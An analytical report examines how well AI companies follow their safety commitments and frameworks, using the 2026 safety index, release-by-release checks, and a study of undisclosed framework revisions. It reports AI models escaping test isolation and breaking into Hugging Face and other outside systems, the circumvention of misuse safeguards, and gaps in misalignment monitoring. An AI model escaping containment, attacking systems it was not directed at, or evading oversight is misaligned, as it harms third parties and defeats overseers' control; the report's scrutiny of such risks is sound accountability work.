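The Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on much more than their promises. It uses 37 indicators in six areas. One area covers the text of safety frameworks, but others cover the tests that companies have run, how their models perform on safety benchmarks, how the companies treat whistleblowers, and how openly they share information. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades.

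Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was preparation for extreme risks from future systems, where no company scored above a D+.

Companies that at least two of the three groups assessed can be compared:

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to 2024) | Text of safety framework | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
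|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

The first column suggests that Google keeps most of its promises, and the second suggests that its safety policy is poor. Both could be true, because a company that promised little can still document that it did what it promised. The companies rank in much the same order in each column, but this does little to confirm the scores, because all three depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves and so favor those that publish a lot. The index also takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence about them, from SaferAI.

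The index deals with secrecy differently from the White House study. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this, so the index has no indicator for it. The index looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Leaving out weight protection avoids marking a company down for lacking a safeguard it may have, but it also means a company's grade doesn't suffer if it keeps quiet about one of its most important safeguards. A reader also can't tell from a C+ that the index didn't assess weight protection.

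The survey can sometimes fill gaps in the public evidence. For example, OpenAI's reply indicated that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, an absence that a search of public documents could not have established. Favourable answers deserve less trust. The index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" and cites the company's own survey response. It lists xAI's implementation as "in progress", although xAI did not return the survey. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

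The grades also depend on each reviewer's judgement, because the institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within an area. The index describes Meta, roughly, as having a good whistleblowing policy and a record of silencing critics. One expert might give such a company a B for the policy and another a D for the record, without either misreading the evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the seven reviewers disagreed. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C is also hard to interpret, because the company may have become less careful, but the institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer.

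Another weakness is that some indicators reflect the institute's own aims. They include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the ban hasn't broken any commitment by declining to sign. One of the seven reviewers also runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

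The effect on the grades is probably small. These are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas, so if reviewers weighted everything equally, they would make up a thirtieth of the total, or at most 0.14 points. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger than that, at 0.38 points. But Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither, so the order of those two companies is not meaningful.

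### Promises that no evidence can settle

Some commitments would be too vague for any method to score. For example, several AI companies might promise a group of governments that they will let outsiders test their models "where appropriate", without setting a deadline.

If an outside group has published tests of a company's model, a researcher can conclude that the company kept its promise to let outsiders test the model where appropriate. But if nobody has tested it, the company can reply that testing was not appropriate, and the promise does not define when it is. Public evidence therefore can't show that the company broke the promise. A researcher who scored the missing test as a zero would be enforcing a rule that the company never accepted.

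The lack of a deadline causes a separate problem. The gap is calculated from the number of safeguards that are due, and without a deadline, none ever are. A company that has arranged no outside tests after three years can say it is still working on them. The Seoul signatories could have said the same about their frameworks if they had not accepted a date.

The Seoul commitments contain both testable and discretionary wording, sometimes in a single sentence. Zhang and colleagues quote one in which companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Releasing a model without first assessing it would be a clear failure, but skipping an assessment before or during training would not, because the company decides when one is appropriate.

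Promises to share warnings pose a different difficulty, because companies may have good reasons to keep the warnings private. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved. Outsiders therefore can't score any one company on this promise. Publishing the number of warnings each member has sent would help, without exposing any vulnerability.

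Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The promise to test models could follow that advice and still leave companies discretion over what to test. It might read: "Before releasing a new flagship model, the company will give an outside tester at least four weeks' access and publish the tester's name and findings, or publish its reasons for not doing so." A researcher could turn this into a few indicators and score most of them on the day of release. Fewer companies might sign such a text, so governments that want many signatories have a reason to prefer "where appropriate".

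## Whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to check than promises to act "where appropriate", because many of their requirements take effect at a specific point. If a company's framework requires a certain safeguard before it releases a model with a certain ability, outsiders can look for the safeguard when the model is released. This check is most informative when the safeguard would have delayed a product or used a lot of computing power, because keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a company is committed to its framework.

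### How to check a release

The check takes four steps:

1. Find the clause in force on the release date.
2. Find its trigger, the event that makes the clause apply, such as a model reaching a given level of ability.
3. Establish whether the model met the trigger.
4. Look for the required safeguard in the system card, the report that an AI company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

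The result is "followed", "not followed", "disputed" or "not knowable". It is disputed if informed people read the clause or the evidence differently, and not knowable if the company hasn't published enough to tell. Disputed and not knowable cases both count as unknowns, U, in the bounds used earlier.

Checking whether a company follows its framework can be awkward from the start, because some companies have two. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how it meets the European Union's code of practice and partly overlaps with the first. Anthropic has a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no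 binding safeguards. (Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and accuses companies of breaking them.) Anthropic could therefore break its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy while still following its compliance framework.

The third step usually depends on tests that the company runs and interprets itself. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, but an outsider who sees only the company's conclusion has no good way to confirm that the calls were reasonable.

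### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was in force at the time, tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

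In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor. However, it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

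OpenAI could have argued that a precautionary rating doesn't trigger the clause. Instead it wrote in the card that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards", so both sides accept that the model counted as High. The framework lists four measures for such a model, and the card supports a different answer for different ones:

| Measure in the framework | What OpenAI reported in the card | Result |
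|---|---|---|
| Security controls, including protection of model weights | A general description of access limits, monitoring and security teams | Not knowable |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of conversations and identity checks, with test results | Followed |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that OpenAI considered inadequate for this purpose | Disputed |
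| Contributions to cyberdefence | Free tools and special access for defenders | Followed |

The framework requires outside auditors to validate security controls regularly, but the card doesn't mention any such validation. The card's passage on security also refers to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", an earlier product, so OpenAI probably carried the passage over from an older card. The controls may well be in place, but a reader can't tell from the card.

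The misuse safeguards are much better documented, but the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around them after about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to detect and stop people who got through. Its framework leaves that judgement to the company, so the result is "followed" even if a reader would have judged the risk differently.

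### The dispute over long-range autonomy

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. A company runs this risk even before it sells the model, because its staff give the model access to code and computers. The framework therefore calls for misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale.

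OpenAI said it did not have safeguards of that standard. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the framework expects the company to describe its safeguards and how well they work.

OpenAI argued that the framework didn't require these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In a note in the card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant that a company-wide deployment needs misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex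 had this ability.

Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law and said that neither its proxy tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy in the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this and should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

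The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework in a table column that describes risks. OpenAI explains there that a model with both abilities might get past the company's technical controls and undermine its handling of every other risk. The misalignment safeguards are in the next column, which lists OpenAI's requirements, and the only condition given for them there is large-scale internal deployment.

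Some of the framework's text supports OpenAI's reading. The heading of that column describes the measures as "guidelines", and elsewhere the framework has staff choose safeguards by first working out how the harm could plausibly happen. If the harm requires autonomy, a model without autonomy may not need the safeguard. A second table explicitly calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category.

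But that second table already covers every High model with long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the separate entry for cybersecurity would add almost nothing. The framework's appendix is harder still to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists several claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI could never truthfully use that claim if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The appendix makes much more sense if the requirement applies to every High cybersecurity model and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that the model lacks autonomy.

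At least one outsider read the clause this way before anyone had a stake in its interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, though it qualifies this with "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed.

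OpenAI could still have met the requirement by showing through tests that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But it admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for this and had relied on proxies. Some other evidence in the card counts against OpenAI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours, and OpenAI described the model's results on simulated networks as suggesting "improved long-horizon autonomy". Neither observation establishes long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, which includes manipulating people when an attack calls for it. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it had not shown this in the way its own appendix describes.

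The framework's wording therefore favours the Midas Project. OpenAI did not follow the clause on the more natural reading, and whether it did on its own, narrower reading depends on an ability that the company could not measure well. "Disputed" is still the fairest entry, because the framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading and no independent body decides such questions before a release. OpenAI would have had a better case if it had published its interpretation before the model came out, rather than in the system card on the same day.

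### Whether an OpenAI model was "Critical" in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated as High, and another was a more capable research prototype. If either was in fact Critical, the same framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

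A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several experts who thought the models had probably met this definition. One of them, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not amount to "all severity levels".

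That concession matters only for the first test. The second doesn't mention severity, and it seems closer to what happened, since the models were given an exercise to solve and chose Hugging Face as a target on their own. People could still argue about whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the attack was "novel", because the framework doesn't define either word.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In its notice on the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised to take the matter to its safety committees under the framework after completing its review. By then it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. On August 7 it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it described a different model as the first it had designated Critical, so the prototype was evidently never rated Critical. OpenAI may thus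 have stopped work on the prototype, as the clause would have required, without conceding that the clause applied, which remains disputed.

The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI had used in February. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks much like long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now, and OpenAI did not address the question in its statement to Nolan.

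### The pause on Astra

A few weeks later OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development of Astra, an upcoming model, until it had the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI described the sequence of events in three announcements, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

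| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| August 7 | The company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and was pausing internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | It had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller tasks |
| August 28 | It restarted the large training run |
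| September 1 | It designated Astra as Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release |

This is the clearest case so far of a framework's threshold changing what a company did. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that kept its framework purely for show would have had good reason to avoid this burden by rating Astra only High.

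The threshold only partly explains the delay. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would presumably have tightened its security after that whatever the framework required. The pause on Astra work is easier to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI announced it on August 7, the day after reaching its conclusion about the model.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI did everything the clause required. "Halt further development" suggests a complete stop, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of the new requirements and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The wording allows this because it requires a halt only until the company has *specified* safeguards of a Critical standard. Read literally, the clause allowed OpenAI to resume as soon as it had written the standard down, but OpenAI also made individual tasks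 meet the new requirements before restarting them.

The 2025 framework did not contain a standard for the Critical level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, eleven days after concluding that Astra might already be at the Critical level. OpenAI was therefore working out the standard when it already had a model that had to meet it, which is when the temptation to set a convenient standard is greatest. The result for Astra is "followed", based on OpenAI's own account of what it paused.

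### Isolation that was not in place

The Hugging Face incident was one of several in 2026 in which AI models reached real outside systems during security tests. These tests are supposed to be isolated so that a model attacking a practice target can't harm anyone else. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" in the same notice that reported the break-in. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered incidents at both companies.

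Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It assessed these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). A model that Meta was developing also entered another organisation's system. A news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), attributes that incident to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. The Indian Express (September 2026) reports that Google's models were involved in a similar case.

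The engineers who ran these tests presumably believed that the isolation worked, since they had little to gain from a leaky test. A company could therefore have described the tests as isolated in a system card in good faith, and an outsider following the four steps would have recorded the safeguard as present. Someone who reads only the documents can notice that a company never mentions a safeguard, but can't tell when the company is wrong about having one.

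The same problem arises when a safeguard covers only some activities. In February, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its monitoring ran over all internal use of its coding models with standard tools. In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The statements are compatible because the first was about staff use and the second included training, but a reader of the February card could easily have assumed that the monitoring covered both.

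### Late reports and missed limits at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The word "experimental" deserves little weight, since anyone with a free Gemini account could use the model within days. But Google's 2023 promise to the White House to report on its significant new models set no deadline. Whether Google kept that promise is disputed, because it did publish a report, but only after the period in which it would have been most useful.

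A later case depends on what counts as a new model. Google promises in its framework to run a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference comes from the extra thinking time, but the rest seems to be a material increase.

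When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise, because the sentence Gallagher quotes requires an evaluation but does not mention publishing it. Nobody outside Google can check whether it ran them.

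xAI's cases are simpler. The draft framework that was all it had at the Seoul deadline consisted largely of placeholders, and Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay. The full version, of August 2025, set a numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe to be true. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

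xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A test of honesty in conversation may indeed be less relevant to a programming tool. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. In any case, xAI could have written an exemption into a document it had finished only days before. Unless the framework contains one that Gallagher overlooked, this is the plainest example of "not followed" among the cases here, and it is plain because xAI chose a number and published the score.

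xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls "just below the threshold" only if it is the share of lies.) The model may have become more honest, or xAI may have adjusted it until it passed. A precise limit makes violations easy to see, but it also gives a company an exact target to aim for.

These examples don't show how often the companies comply with their frameworks. The Midas Project looks for violations, and nobody has checked every clause that applied to every release. The companies may have followed hundreds of routine requirements that no watchdog would report, and they may have broken others in ways that public documents don't reveal.

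### Anthropic's own reports of missed steps

Anthropic has disclosed some failures that no outsider could have found. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed ways it had fallen short. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to placeholder tests. In some evaluations, staff had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic concluded that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

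The delay hardly matters, but weak testing could matter a good deal, because a model that performs below its real ability may appear not to have reached a threshold. The company would then not have to apply the safeguards attached to that threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for voluntarily disclosing this. But a company that reports its own lapses also decides which ones to look for and how serious they were.

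### What METR found with private access

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR had access to material that wasn't in the public version of the report, so it could compare the company's public account with some of the evidence behind it, which readers of system cards can't do.

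METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

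Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies that scored zero for protecting model weights could reasonably ask for the benefit of the doubt, but in this case the withheld evidence counted against the safeguard.

A conclusion that risk is low because the models are limited holds only while they stay limited. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review the same month, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated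 this acceleration.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. On November 10, five days after METR's estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. METR's work may or may not have influenced the decision.

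Readers can't judge the disagreement over the August report for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason was that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up their own research. This is a serious reason, similar to the one for not disclosing how a company guards its model weights. But the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

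## How AI safety commitments are rewritten

A company that falls short of its own safety framework can close the gap by doing what it promised or by promising less. In October 2024, Anthropic promised slightly less. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to test its models every three months, and staff had finished one set of tests three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The reason is sensible, and Anthropic admitted the lapse, but someone who read only the new version would have seen a six-month rule that Anthropic was easily meeting.

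The bounds introduced earlier have the same weakness. In the example of an organisation with 20 declared safeguards, 3 were absent and 6 undetermined, so between 15% and 45% were missing. If the organisation installs the three absent safeguards, the range becomes 0% to 30% (6/20). If it instead deletes the promises to install them, the range becomes 0% to 35% (6/17), although its systems are unchanged. An outsider can distinguish the two cases only by comparing the new list of promises with the old one.

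Scores for frameworks also go out of date when companies rewrite the frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all replaced the texts that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025.

Just after the Seoul deadline, The Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of violating its framework, published a tracker of whether signatories had kept their promises by then (The Midas Project, 2025). Its later tracker, the AI Policy Watchtower, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures the share of policy changes that companies disclose, which a log of edits alone cannot show.

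### How Zhu traced the changes

Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the companies had issued a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 of these revisions, counting a commitment once for each revision it went through. The companies explained eight of the 12 revisions. The other four were by xAI, which published no explanations.

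For each revision, Zhu looked in the newer text for a match to each commitment in the older one, then searched the newer text for new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, the threshold or trigger that activates it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may", for example, makes a commitment less binding. Rewording or reordering alone did not count. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

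The next step was to ask whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of the change. Three cases show the possible answers:

| Change | What the company's explanation contained | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Both phrases | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | A line about "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
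| OpenAI's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" became a discretionary clause on outside testing | Nothing, in a list of twelve changes | Silent |

If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which the company partly announced *P* and left *S* silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict form treats a vague mention as silence, while the lenient form gives the company credit for it.

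Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments in Anthropic's April 2026 revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. All five changes appear in it, so both rates are zero for anyone who reads it. The version history and changelog alone identify three of the five.

One of the other two concerns feedback on Risk Reports, the assessments that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report. In version 3.1, Anthropic promises to ask for internal feedback but does not specify who will give it. The changelog mentions a change in how the company uses internal feedback, but not that it dropped the requirement for separate reviewers. Zhu codes this change as partly announced.

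The last change affects which unreleased models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 included any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 instead compares internal models with those covered by an earlier Risk Report. Once one report has covered a risky internal model, the next may be able to leave out a new model that is equally risky, even if both are riskier than any public model. Neither the version history nor the changelog mentions this change. With one change partly announced and one unannounced, the strict rate is (1 + 1)/5 = 40% and the lenient rate is 1/5 = 20%. Neither change is dramatic, and Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification.

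### What the companies' explanations left out

The eight revisions that came with an explanation gave these results:

| Revision | Form of explanation | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
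| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

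The companies' explanations therefore described about a third of the changes clearly, another third vaguely, and the rest not at all. xAI has no silence rate because Zhu defines silence relative to an explanation, and xAI gave none. This omission favors xAI, since counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it to another document. The share falls to 70% if commitments that became both stronger and weaker are left out. These figures exclude the 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the loosened share would be about 48%. Additions deserve some credit, but adding a commitment to publish a report doesn't make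 up for removing a commitment to stop.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the difference almost disappears (33% compared with 30%). So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

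Zhu considers two explanations for why weakenings go unmentioned more often. People who write a changelog may record what they meant to do and miss individual commitments that changed along the way, but that doesn't explain why they would miss weakenings more often. Decoupling fits better, because a company that wants to look safe has more reason to advertise new promises than lost ones. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the staff who write changelogs may just be proud of what they have added.

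### How far to trust the figures

An AI model, Claude, first coded the changes. Zhu, the only human coder, then checked about a third of the rows individually and a small sample of the others. Claude coded the changes three more times, and Zhu re-examined every row where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Zhu's later checks also used versions of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote two of the eight revisions in the table. Agreement among similar models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could share the same mistakes.

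The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so a different coder would probably change the headline figure by a few percentage points.

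The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Most of the fall in the lenient rate came from deciding that a general remark in an explanation was specific enough to count as a partial announcement. If a company gets credit for a whole section of its framework whenever it announces any change in that section, the strict rate drops to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

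Eight revisions are also very few for comparing how often weakenings and strengthenings were silent. Zhu's test gives a 2.2% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, but it treats every change as independent, and changes in the same revision share an author and an explanation. A cruder check is to count revisions. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight, which would happen at most about 3.5% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. However, some of those comparisons rest on very few changes, since OpenAI strengthened only two existing commitments. The pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Nobody has made the same measurement for other published standards, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

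### The pledges to pause

The revisions that have drawn the most criticism concern promises to stop training or releasing a model until it is safe enough. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The wording changed as follows:

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (2025) | If clearly ahead, will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (2026) |
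| OpenAI | No release of a model above "medium risk" (2023) | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | No provision for comparing its risk with competitors' | May take into account how much risk it adds relative to competitors (2025) |
| Meta | "we will stop development and implement the measures" for an unmitigated critical risk (2025) | "we will implement the measures" (2026) |

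Anthropic's change is the clearest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2024 version allowed interim measures when the required safeguards weren't ready, and Zhu codes this weakening as silent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. ASL-3, in the table, is Anthropic's name for one such set of measures.

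Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and it must delay until it matches them. It has no duty to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which in a close race is when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause anyway and would strongly consider doing so. The definition of "highly capable" rests on the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said in November it had met.

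OpenAI's earlier limit and its 2025 clause about rivals drew attention at the time, and Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision. OpenAI included the clause in its list of changes, so it weakened this commitment openly. The clause gave OpenAI a way out of its pledge, but the company still acted on the pledge in August 2026, when it paused some of its work on Astra.

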